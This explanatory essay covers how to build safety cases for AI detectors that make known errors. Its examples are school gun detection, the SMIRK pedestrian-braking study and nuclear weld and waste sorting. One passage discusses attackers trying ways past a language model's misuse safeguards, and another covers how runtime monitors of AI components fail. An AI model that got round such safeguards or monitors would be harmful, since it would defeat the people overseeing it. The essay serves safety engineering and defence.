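Omnilert initially told CBS News that the system had "operated as designed" (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*). The software had flagged a possible threat and people had reviewed it. The district's superintendent at the time agreed. After the students sued, Omnilert apologised for what they had gone through. It said it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It also said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

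This is a reasonable defence of the software, but a weaker defence of the whole system. A design that relies on human review must also make it hard to act on an alert without knowing the result. Who was responsible for this at Kenwood is in dispute. According to the complaint, the district had chosen the setting that notified administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's team approved an alert.

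The four students filed their suit on 17 November 2026 in Baltimore County Circuit Court. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal and police officers. The students want damages and an order that would stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the claims, and Omnilert says it will respond in court. The district still uses the system in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

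### A miss without a mistake by the model

Nine months before the Kenwood alert, a detector from the same company, Omnilert, was running at Antioch High School in Nashville but missed a real gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student there fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another before killing himself.

Omnilert had told CBS News that the gun was not visible to the camera, so no vision-based system could have found it. It made a narrower claim to Undark for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, saying that there were cameras at the location but that the student did not brandish the gun in view of any camera "running visual gun detection". This leaves open whether a camera without the software had a view of the gun. Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn on detection on every eligible camera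 where they can.

If Omnilert is right, the model made no error, because it never received a picture of the gun. A test of the model on images would not count Antioch as a miss. For the students in the cafeteria it plainly was one, since there was a gun in the room and no alarm. The chance that the whole system catches a gun is

*v* × *d* × *r*,

where *v* is the chance that the gun comes into view of a camera running the software, *d* is the chance that the model then flags it, and *r* is the chance that people then confirm the alert and act on it. If *v* is 50%, *d* is 99% and *r* is 95%, the system catches 47% of guns. A perfect model would raise that only to 47.5%, so the money would be better spent on cameras, or on a safeguard that doesn't need to see the gun.

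Antioch had no metal detectors. Critics of the district's security told Undark that metal detectors would probably have found the gun. Unlike a camera, a metal detector can find a gun inside a bag or a pocket. But a scanner at the door can also raise many false alarms, as the Evolv figures show.

The human review also takes time. It took one to two minutes at Kenwood, whereas the Antioch shooting lasted 17 seconds. If the gun had first come into a camera's view when the shooting began, a correct alert could have brought an ambulance or a lockdown sooner but could not have prevented the shots. Skipping the review would save those minutes but send the police to every false alarm.

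A survivor of the shooting sued Omnilert in 2026. The suit alleges that the company knew or should have known that camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility could all cause its system to fail, according to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*.

### Do people stop responding?

The principal at Kenwood took a false alarm too seriously. Researchers have paid more attention to the opposite reaction, the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms ignore the next alarm or respond to it late.

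In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms of varying reliability. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* reports that about 90% of the volunteers responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all of them or to none. If only 1% of a detector's alarms were true, people who matched their responses this way would ignore nearly every alarm, including nearly every real one, though this extrapolates far beyond the laboratory result.

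Frequent alarms that need no action may slow people's response to later ones. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, used video to observe 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which patients' monitors raised 5,070 alarms. No action was needed for 99% of the clinical alarms on the ordinary ward and 87% of those in intensive care. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when the patient's monitor had raised more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. The study could not rule out that the nurses were slower because they were busier at those times.

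False alarms may lead to more deaths when a real threat arrives. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher.

Other researchers have found little or no effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?*, and found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether its residents took shelter. This may be because people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 alerts that warned controllers of a possible collision, 45% of which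 were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond, and there was no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

Air traffic controllers can see where the aircraft are, so a false alert does little harm and a true one often confirms what they already know. A school safety officer who receives a picture with every alert is in a similar position, which is some reason for optimism. But a false-alarm rate of 45% is far below 99%, and around three quarters of American tornado warnings are false. Only the children's hospital study had false alarms about as common as Baltimore County's, and it found that people responded more slowly.

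### When a lower threshold makes things worse

Omnilert's argument that a missed gun is the worst outcome favours a low threshold. So does the weld example, where an alarm was worth raising at a probability of only 0.4%. Both arguments hold only if the people who receive the alarms keep checking them properly.

Suppose the imaginary gun detector originally had a higher threshold, at which it caught 95 of the 100 guns and raised 1,000 false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches four more guns but adds 9,000 false alarms. If staff respond in time to 90% of real alarms at the higher threshold, they stop about 86 of the 100 guns (95 × 0.90). If the extra false alarms reduce that response rate to 80%, they stop only about 79 (99 × 0.80), so the school is less safe even though the detector misses fewer guns.

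A fall of four percentage points in the response rate, to about 86%, cancels the whole benefit. The better the detector already is, the smaller the fall needed to cancel the benefit, because there are fewer misses left to eliminate.

The extra false alarms can also hurt people directly. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the additional 9,000, armed police respond to 90 more harmless scenes, and at most four more guns are found. Any of those responses could end as the one at Kenwood did, or worse if someone runs.

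A school can set a low threshold for sending doubtful images to a reviewer and call the police only when the reviewer confirms a threat, which is roughly how Baltimore County meant its system to work. The low threshold is acceptable as long as the reviewer stays alert and nobody else acts on unreviewed alarms. A school can check the reviewer's alertness with planted images, as airports do with their screeners.

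## How is a safety case built around a known error rate?

Engineers who accept that a detector makes mistakes can start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to how many mistakes they can allow. That limit becomes a requirement on the detector. The safety case then has to show that the detector meets the requirement and that there is a way to handle the mistakes it still makes.

### Working back from the harm

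Suppose a site has 100 real hazards a year, and its owner will accept no more than 0.01 harmful events a year, or one per century. A miss causes harm one time in ten if nothing else catches it. (These numbers are invented.) The expected number of harmful events per year is

*H* × *m* × *b* × *h*,

where *H* is the number of hazards, *m* is the detector's miss rate, *b* is the chance that the backup fails on a hazard the detector has missed, and *h* is the chance that an unprotected miss causes harm. To keep this at or below a target *T*, the miss rate must satisfy

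*m* ≤ *T* / (*H* × *b* × *h*).

If the backup fails on 1% of the detector's misses, the detector can be allowed to miss at most 0.01 / (100 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 10% of hazards. Without a backup, *b* is 1 and the limit falls to 0.1%.

The backup makes the detector much easier to build and test. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector's miss rate is below 10% takes 29 hazards without a miss, compared with 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. But the company must also show that the backup fails on no more than 1% of misses, so the backup must catch about 300 misses in a row. A detector that misses one hazard in ten needs about 3,000 hazards to produce 300 misses, so testing the two together takes about as many hazards as showing a 0.1% miss rate for a detector alone. The company saves effort only if it can test the backup separately, for example because the backup is a mechanical barrier that works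 equally well however hard the hazard is to see.

Dependence between the detector and its backup also lowers the allowed miss rate. If the backup fails on 1% of ordinary hazards but has what the nuclear handbook calls low dependence on the detector, it fails on about 6% of the hazards the detector misses, and the detector's allowed miss rate drops from 10% to 1.7%.

Paterson and colleagues outline a similar derivation for a car that has to obey stop signs. They begin with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which could come from the record of a careful and competent driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches, so the engineers work out how many of these the detector has to get right, and at what distance, for the car to stop without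 braking hard. They conclude that the detector must find the sign, in the right place, in 95% of pictures taken within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the steps in between, so the 95% only illustrates the method.

They also require false detections in less than 1% of pictures. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, 1% would mean a phantom stop sign every ten seconds, so the car cannot brake for each one. It has to wait until the detector has found the sign in several pictures, and how well that works depends on how often false detections occur in consecutive pictures.

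### Three claims about the remaining errors

A requirement that allows some misses does not specify what happens after a miss. Adelard's 2026 report for ONR sets out three claims that a company can make about an AI component's failures.

The company can claim that the failure is tolerable because it would not lead to a hazard. A weld detector that only decides which radiographs an inspector reads first might qualify, as long as the inspector still reads them all. The company must still show that the AI is worth having because, as Adelard points out, even a random number generator would be safe if every possible output were harmless.

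A safety case can instead claim that the failure could cause a hazard but that something else, either automatic or human, prevents the hazard. The 10% in the invented example depends on this claim.

A safety case can instead claim that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because the AI prevents or reduces greater risks. The AI might do a job that nobody could do before, do an existing job better, or keep a worker away from radiation. This claim also needs an error rate, because nobody can weigh a benefit against a harm of unknown size. Adelard doubts that a slight improvement on some inputs would be enough, particularly if the AI also introduces significant new ways to fail.

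One system may need different claims for different hazards, or for different parts of the same hazard. In the invented example, the backup prevents harm from 99% of the misses. The other 1% cause up to 0.01 harmful events a year, which the company has to justify by the system's benefits.

A safety case cannot be built around a known error rate if the requirement says that the detector must find every crack. According to Adelard, an AI component will fail any requirements "that are written in absolutes" because it will not respond accurately to every possible input. A single miss violates such a requirement but does not show how many more misses to expect. A usable requirement states which inputs it covers and what performance is acceptable. The acceptable performance may differ between large and small defects, or between misses and false alarms.

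### What monitors can and cannot catch

A company that claims something else will prevent the harm often relies on monitors, which automatically check the AI while it runs. Adelard distinguishes them by whether they examine the input, the AI's internal state or the output.

An input monitor checks that the AI is working under the conditions it was built for. This is easy for a temperature reading but hard for a picture, because a requirement such as good lighting is difficult to turn into a test that a computer can apply to any image. A monitor can learn from the training data what normal pictures look like, but then it has the same gaps as the detector. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors of this kind. Sometimes it is simpler to change the surroundings, for example by installing lamps and checking the light level.

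An internal monitor checks for signs of uncertainty in the network, such as a low confidence value or an answer that changes when the picture changes slightly. The monitor is usually part of the AI or depends on its outputs, so the two can fail together. Adelard warns against using these confidence values in reliability calculations.

An output monitor keeps the AI's output within limits known to be safe. It works well for a controller, because a simple device can stop a valve from opening too far regardless of the AI's command. It is much less useful for a detector, whose only outputs are an alarm and no alarm. Either output is plausible for any weld, so a monitor that checks only the output cannot distinguish a miss from a correct clearance.

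A conventional system can rarely take over when a monitor finds a problem, so a person usually has to. That person may not have been paying attention and may be out of practice.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York have developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building a safety case around a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages, which Paterson and colleagues revised in their 2025 paper. Each stage produces a set of documents and a template argument that links them to the claim that the component is safe in its setting.

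**Stage 1** sets the scope. Engineers take the hazards from an analysis of the whole system and decide what the component must do to control them. They have to consider both the other equipment that could catch the component's failures, which may reduce what they require of it, and the people who oversee it. Hawkins and colleagues specifically mention automation bias in those people. The safety argument therefore includes an estimate of how well the backups work from the start.

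Stage 2 turns the safety requirements into measurable ones, such as a maximum miss rate and the range of weather in which the detector must meet it. Some errors matter more than others; reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than reading it as 30 mph. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too much on any single measure. However, the stop-sign example in the 2025 paper combines misses, false detections and position errors into one score, which must reach 0.90. Paterson and colleagues ask for evidence that this score satisfies all three original requirements. That evidence is essential because the score summarises performance over many alarm thresholds and does not fix the miss rate at the threshold the car will use.

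**Stage 3** covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so engineers have to remove from the data any signs not used there. To show how much accurate labels matter, Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

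In **Stage 4**, the developers train the models and log their decisions and the reasons for them. Several models may meet the requirements, some with fewer misses and others with fewer false alarms, so the log must also explain why the developers chose the one they did.

In **stage 5**, the chosen model undergoes independent tests on data that its developers have not used. The testers deliberately include many hard cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light. This helps to find weaknesses, but the raw error rate from such a test is not the rate to expect on the road. Anyone using the results in a calculation of harmful events must first weight each condition by how often it occurs, as Dong and colleagues do.

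In **Stage 6**, the engineers put the model into the system. In the 2021 version, they keep an "erroneous behaviour log" of the wrong outputs that earlier tests lead them to expect and the wrong inputs that could reach the model. The system's designers must then show that the system will detect the errors that could violate a safety requirement and respond acceptably. For example, a pedestrian may vanish from a few pictures because something blocks the view. Since people do not disappear in reality, the system can treat the pedestrian as still there.

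Hawkins and colleagues also describe a pedestrian detector that needs to be right in only 80% of pictures, because the car uses the majority result from several pictures in a row. If errors were independent, the majority of five pictures would be right about 94% of the time. Real errors tend to come in runs, so the gain would be smaller.

The 2025 version replaces this log with one that records assumptions about the hardware, the sensors and the inputs the model will receive. Engineers must monitor whether the model still meets its requirements in use and have a fallback in case it doesn't. They must also check whether the requirements themselves are still suitable. One system for diagnosing prostate cancer had a hazard that its designers had not identified, in which it correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue. These additions are useful, but the 2021 log gave the system's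 designers a direct account of how the model was likely to go wrong, and a company that follows the newer version would benefit from keeping that log too.

### SMIRK, a complete example

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to a system that brakes a simulated car to avoid hitting pedestrians. They published the whole safety case with the software and data, so anyone can check the argument against the numbers.

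SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a neural network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. If the network detects a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the picture resembles the training data, and a few simple rules check that the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks. The simulated world is a country road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

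SMIRK's top requirement, that it brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian, allows no errors. Borg and colleagues made it testable by splitting it into two hazards. Missing a pedestrian could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, can also kill, and the driver can do nothing about it. They therefore allowed misses in up to 7% of pictures within 50 metres, but false alarms in only 0.1% of pictures within 80 metres.

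Borg and colleagues did not derive SMIRK's error limits from a tolerable number of deaths. They took the requirement to detect 93% of pedestrians from an example given by Hawkins and colleagues, and based the limits on misses and false alarms on earlier research. They did test whether the 93% figure worked for SMIRK.

An independent team ran the final tests on 208,884 pictures.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar inputs |
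|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per picture within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone raised too many false alarms. Its developers had set the alarm threshold to meet the 0.1% limit on their own data, but the rate doubled with new people and new shapes. The check for unfamiliar inputs fixed this. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar things much less accurately than familiar ones, so SMIRK rejects any object with a large rebuilding error.

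The check rejected every cube and pyramid in the test, but it also rejected people. Within 80 metres, false alarms fell from 330 to 23 while misses rose from 210 to 2,972, or about nine extra misses for every false alarm removed. In roughly half of the original false alarms, the detector had found a real child but marked the position inaccurately, so braking would have been right. Whether the check is worth using depends on how well the driver responds when the detector misses someone, and a driver used to SMIRK may be slower to brake than one who has never had it.

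With the check, SMIRK meets every limit in the table, but the paper is inconsistent about one of them. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of the five-picture runs, whereas the results use a limit of 3%. The complete system's rate is 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

The other problem is that 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were of one person, a male road worker. The test pictures contain only two other people, a woman in business clothes and a child. The training pictures had shown only two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the check presumably classed the road worker as unfamiliar. A rough calculation from the published counts puts his miss rate within 50 metres at between 8% and 9%, over the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the hardest group, but not for the road worker, although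 road workers spend more time in the road than most pedestrians do.

The researchers then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked as soon as it could in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and SMIRK hardly slowed it. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. The detector made no mistake in either case, so even a perfect detector would not have prevented these collisions. In 13 more tests, SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape.

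Borg and colleagues recorded SMIRK's known weaknesses in an erroneous behaviour log. SMIRK often misses people who are partly outside the camera's view, and with the check, it missed them in 22% of such pictures. It also has trouble with children who are far away. The autoencoder is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK doesn't use it for objects less than 10 metres away. SMIRK is also designed to keep rejecting an object once it has rejected it as unfamiliar, whatever later pictures show, so one wrong rejection can leave a pedestrian without automatic braking.

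The size of the test also gives a false sense of security. Over 200,000 pictures of the same three people are good evidence of how SMIRK handles those three, but very weak evidence of how it would handle a fourth person. SMIRK's makers say that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for road vehicles

Carmakers already had two safety standards that apply to a system like SMIRK. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed, such as a camera system failing to recognise a person in an unusual pose. Most of a detector's misses fall under ISO 21448, but that standard leaves each company to work out what evidence about a learned component is good enough.

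ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, fills in some of that detail. It treats inadequate outputs from an AI component as a source of risk in their own right and extends the two older standards to cover them. It covers the component's whole life, including its safety requirements, its data, its testing, the argument that it is safe and the monitoring of vehicles on the road. AMLAS supported this work, according to Paterson and colleagues. ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply a miss rate that is acceptable for every pedestrian detector, so a manufacturer still has to derive one for its own vehicle. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.)

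### A numerical target or ALARP?

A safety case can argue that the risk is below a fixed number or that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) recommends making both arguments separately.

A fixed target and the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, each cover a weakness in the other. A company might do everything reasonably practicable and still have a detector that is too dangerous to use, which a fixed target would rule out. But a target might also be so easy to meet that the company could stop improving the detector early. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning device for a minor risk that people have always accepted without one. Even a device that often fails to warn is better than none, so a target based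 on the existing risk would be easy to meet. ALARP would still require the company to improve the device where it reasonably could.

Kläs and colleagues also show how to do the numerical argument properly, using another stop-sign detector. They want 99.99% confidence that the chance of the detector missing a sign without warning that it may be wrong is below 0.2%. In a test with 100,000 pictures of stop signs, a rate of exactly 0.2% would produce 200 such misses on average, but a detector with a higher rate could also produce 200 by luck. To reach the required confidence, the detector must have fewer than 149 such misses.

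This assumes the car never leaves the conditions covered by the test. But a test on German roads doesn't cover what happens if the car crosses into France or Germany redesigns its signs. Kläs and colleagues suppose that such changes affect 0.05% of cases. They assume that the detector fails in all of them, because nobody can test every situation outside the intended conditions. The allowed miss rate on German roads then falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%, which allows only about 105 misses in the test.

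Many safety cases mention unfamiliar conditions and monitors but leave them out of the calculation. Kläs and colleagues want to include them, because omitting them can make the system look safer than it is, or hide the benefit of a monitor that works. The 0.05% usually cannot come from statistics alone. It also needs expert judgement, and Kläs and colleagues recommend that the experts be pessimistic.

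### When the threat adapts

People who want to misuse a language model can keep trying different ways past its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) therefore allows for the safeguards sometimes failing. Its hypothetical developer hires testers to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses a model to estimate how much misuse that effort would discourage. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, so that it can respond if the risk rises. The effort an attacker needs has the same role in this safety case as the miss rate has in one for a crack detector, but it can change much faster.

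### Objections to stating an error rate

#### The number may be false precision

A precise figure such as 0.2% at 99.99% confidence is less certain than it looks, because the confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the test sample. It does not account for error in the expert's guess about trips to France, or for the possibility that the test pictures all show the same few people. SMIRK's requirements are also precise, but one of them came from an example in a guidance document. More fundamentally, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) are concerned in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that methods for assuring AI lack the theories needed to be confident about how a system will behave. Engineers can explain why a thicker beam carries more weight, but they have no comparable explanation of why a network that recognised one person will recognise the next.

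This is a good reason to distrust a single figure, but leaving it out does not help, because a company still has to decide whether to keep a backup, and any decision implies some view of how often the detector misses. It is better to state a range and see whether the decision changes within it. In the invented example, the backup might fail on anything from 1% to 6% of misses, so the allowed miss rate ranges from 10% down to 1.7%. A detector that misses 1% of hazards is good enough across that range, but one that misses 5% is good enough only on the optimistic assumption, so the company should find out more about the backup before relying on it.

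A range does not fully answer Bloomfield and Rushby, because a test can miss a whole type of failure that nobody thought to include. That is a reason to keep a backup that works on a different principle, even if its calculated benefit is small.

#### A stated error rate may become permission for harm

If a requirement allows a 7% miss rate, a team that reaches 6.9% may see no reason to keep improving the detector. The people who bear the risk have usually not agreed to it, and an average can hide that the risk falls mostly on a few of them, as it did on SMIRK's road worker.

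The ALARP test is meant to prevent the first problem by requiring a company that meets its 7% target to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. Solving the second problem needs separate limits for each group of people or type of defect. Both remedies depend on the company publishing its error rate, because otherwise nobody can demand a lower or fairer one.

Fear of liability also gives companies a reason to avoid stating an error rate. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for a system that exists only in a simulator. A carmaker has far more to fear from a document that predicts how many pedestrians its detector will miss. No company gains by withholding the figure if a regulator demands it from all of them.

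#### People make mistakes too

Inspectors miss cracks and drivers miss stop signs, and few of them had to prove their error rate. Holding a detector to a much stricter standard could keep a worse system in use. Comparing the detector with people is therefore one sensible way to set the target, as Paterson and colleagues do with their careful and competent driver.

But a detector should not replace a person just because it performs better. In the earlier example with 10,000 hazards, the detector missed half as many as the reviewer would alone, yet removing the reviewer would let 225 more through, even if the detector's and reviewer's errors were highly dependent. The safety case should therefore include the human error rate as well.

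Software mistakes can also affect many sites at once, whereas a tired inspector misses cracks at only one. Adelard warns that a systematic fault can make many identical AI systems fail together, so if the detector cannot detect a type of crack, every site that uses it will miss that type.

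## How does this work in nuclear weld inspection and waste sorting?

British nuclear companies want detectors to read radiographs of welds and sort radioactive waste, with people or instruments checking for mistakes. Those checks can find a detector's misses only if they include items it has passed, because checking the items it has flagged reveals only false alarms.

### The 2023 and 2026 sandboxes

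In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a proposed design before anyone applies for permission to use it. ONR led one from September 2025 to March 2026 with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. Four companies took part: Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services (which decommissions old power stations) and NNB Generation Company (which is building Hinkley Point C). When it announced the results, ONR reported more than 20 participants from ten organisations.

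Participants in workshops on weld inspection and waste sorting drafted parts of mock safety cases and discussed what evidence each would need, but they did not approve a finished design. None of the proposed models keeps learning after training. The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team of inspectors would assess any real application.

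An earlier sandbox, which ONR and the Environment Agency ran in 2023, looked at AI for structural inspection and for a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed box. The participants did not think it was possible at the time to put a figure on an AI component's reliability, and they feared that such figures could encourage the wrong behaviour. They recommended that a company assume the component fails, with a probability of 1, where a failure could have significant consequences.

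Assuming that the detector misses everything is also a mistake, but a much safer one than assuming that it is perfect. In the calculation, every hazard then reaches the backup measures, so the safety case has to show that they are good enough on their own. The drawback is that the result is the same for a good detector and a useless one. The weld proposal in the 2026 sandbox, however, sets a numerical target, so at least some companies now expect to defend one.

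### Reading the radiographs

A person now examines each weld radiograph for defects such as pores, long gas cavities called wormholes, and places where the metal has not fused. A missed defect could let radioactive material leak. In the proposed design, one model sorts the radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and a second model sorts the defects into "actionable" and "acceptable". A qualified radiographer then reviews every radiograph with actionable defects, but only a sample of the cleared radiographs.

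The target is to detect 90% of actionable defects at 95% confidence, which ONR calls the current industry standard. Suppose the models process 10,000 radiographs, of which 100 (1%) show an actionable defect. If the models detect exactly 90% of those, they flag 90 defective welds and clear ten. If they also flag 6.5% of the sound welds, as the network in the earlier example did, they clear about 9,270 radiographs in total, including the ten with defects.

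The radiographer now rereads a random 10% of the cleared radiographs, or about 930. On average, that sample contains one of the ten missed defects, which the radiographer may or may not find. The other nine defective welds go into service unless a later safeguard catches them. A better radiographer would hardly help, because they could still only find defects in the sample.

The sample is more useful for measuring the miss rate, although that takes time. If the radiographer finds no defects in 930 cleared radiographs, there could still be about 30 among all 9,270, at 95% confidence. Over ten batches of this size, the radiographer would find about ten defects, which would put the average number of misses between about five and 18 per batch. (This assumes that the radiographer spots every defect in the sample. If not, the real number is higher.)

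#### Making the sample a stronger backup

A company can get more protection from the same sample by deciding in advance what happens when it contains a miss. Di Francesco and colleagues note that in pipework, anomalies in a random sample of radiographs trigger further testing. Suppose that finding a single missed defect obliges the company to reread every cleared radiograph, and that the radiographer spots 90% of the defects they see. Each missed defect then has a 9% chance of turning up in the sample, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is

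1 − (1 − 0.09)^10 = 61%.

With the rule, the radiographer would find on average between five and six of the ten missed defects, compared with 0.9 without it. However, the company would have to reread all the cleared radiographs in about six batches out of ten, and would lose much of the time saved. If a better detector missed two defects per batch instead of ten, the chance of a full reread would fall to 17%.

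The company could also reread the cleared radiographs that came closest to setting off an alarm. This would probably catch more misses than a random sample of the same size, but it would not give a fair estimate of the miss rate. The radiographer could split their time between the two kinds of sample, using one to catch misses and the other to estimate the miss rate.

#### What the 90% applies to

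The 2023 sandbox put the probability of detection for human inspectors at around 90%. A model that finds 90% of defects may not match that, because a defect has to pass more steps in the new design. The first model has to flag it, the second has to call it actionable, and the radiographer has to agree. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 73% of actionable defects make it through all three. The real figure would probably be higher, because a defect that is obvious at one step tends to be obvious at the next. If the errors were independent, each model would need to be right about 95% of the time for the two models together to reach 90%.

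ONR does not specify whether the target covers the first model, both models, or the whole process including the radiographer. Its description of the radiographer's job is also inconsistent, because the radiographer reviews all the radiographs with actionable defects in one passage but only samples the AI's decisions in another. ONR also does not say who, if anyone, looks at the defects that the second model classifies as acceptable, although a dangerous defect in that group is as much a miss as one in the cleared group.

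The 90% also needs a flaw size. People find large flaws more often than small ones, and *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) measures this for an inspector who looked through a set of weld images. How easily the inspector could detect a flaw varied over sizes from about 15 to 40 microns, largely because the welds differed in thickness. The paper fits a curve of the form

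POD(*a*) = Φ((*a* − μ)/σ),

where POD is the probability of detection, *a* is the size of the flaw, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the size that the inspector finds half the time, and σ sets how gradually detection improves with size. The inspector finds flaws of size μ + 1.28σ 90% of the time. Because the images contain a limited number of flaws, the paper also calculates an upper 95% confidence bound on that size, known as *a*90/95.

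A 90% detection target for "actionable defects" does not show how detection varies with flaw size. A model could meet the target by finding every large flaw but missing most of the small ones, or by missing one in ten flaws of every size, and the risks in these two cases are very different.

#### A test without any sound welds

ONR reports that the companies train and test the weld models on images of each type of defect, with no normal images in either set. This makes sense for the second model, which should receive only defects. In the example above, however, about 99% of the welds the first model checks would be sound. The model can learn something from the sound metal around a defect, but the test cannot measure how often it would flag a radiograph with no defect.

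ONR wants companies to set the balance between misses and false alarms in the requirements, but its summary of the weld proposal includes a target only for detection. A program that flagged every image would meet that target with 100% detection, but it would be useless.

The potential saving is about £20 million for a typical new power station. Some of it may come from speed, as the design could allow robots to weld and machine the metal at the same time. Hall's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* reports that Paolo Picca, ONR's innovation lead, also expected AI to reduce workers' exposure to radiation during inspections and to allow more comprehensive checks. It is unclear how much of the £20 million would remain if most of the cleared radiographs had to be reread.

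### Sorting the waste

Old nuclear sites hold a mixture of low-level waste and more radioactive intermediate-level waste, which costs more to store. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) explained in 2025 that sorting the mixture by hand is complex and hazardous, so sites put all mixed waste in the more expensive categories. Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* describes how workers at the former Oldbury power station sort debris from old fuel elements, wearing full protective equipment and using gripping tools over thick protective walls.

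In the design from the 2026 sandbox, a model picks out specific items by their appearance, which operators now do by eye. A gamma detector, which uses no machine learning, then checks the radioactivity of those items. ONR puts the model's current detection performance at about 80%. The manual process also uses gamma checks and has had no "misconsignments", meaning waste sent down the wrong route. The companies want to keep that record while sorting faster.

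Suppose the model should pick out the 1,000 intermediate-level items from 10,000 items of waste. It finds 80% of them and wrongly picks out 500 others.

| | Model picks out | Model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-level items | 800 | 200 |
| Other items | 500 | 8,500 |
| Does the gamma detector check them? | Yes | No |

Even a perfect gamma detector would correct all 500 false alarms but find none of the 200 missed items, because those stay with the other waste and never pass in front of it. In the earlier formula, the chance that this backup fails on a miss is therefore 1. If the other waste goes to low-level disposal, 20% of the intermediate-level items go with it.

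#### Two ways to catch the misses

The obvious remedy is to also measure the waste that the model has passed. If a second gamma measurement caught 99% of the items that the model missed, two would remain instead of 200. Measuring waste in bulk is harder than measuring items one at a time, because the surrounding waste can shield a radioactive object. The company might therefore have to spread the waste out or measure it in small batches. The model would still be useful, because a gamma reading from a whole batch does not show which object a robot should remove.

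The other remedy is to have the model pick out low-level items instead, and send everything else to intermediate-level storage by default. A miss then leaves a fairly harmless object in an expensive store. The dangerous mistake would be to pick out an intermediate-level item as low-level, but the gamma detector checks the items the model picks out. The NDA already treats unsorted waste as intermediate-level, so every item correctly removed would save money, and misses would leave things no worse than they are today.

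ONR does not specify which items the model looks for or where the rest of the waste goes. The gamma detector "verifies the radioactivity" of the chosen items, which suggests that the model looks for the more radioactive ones. If so, the 80% figure would be a serious weakness without a further check. If the model looks for low-level items instead, the 80% figure mostly limits the savings.

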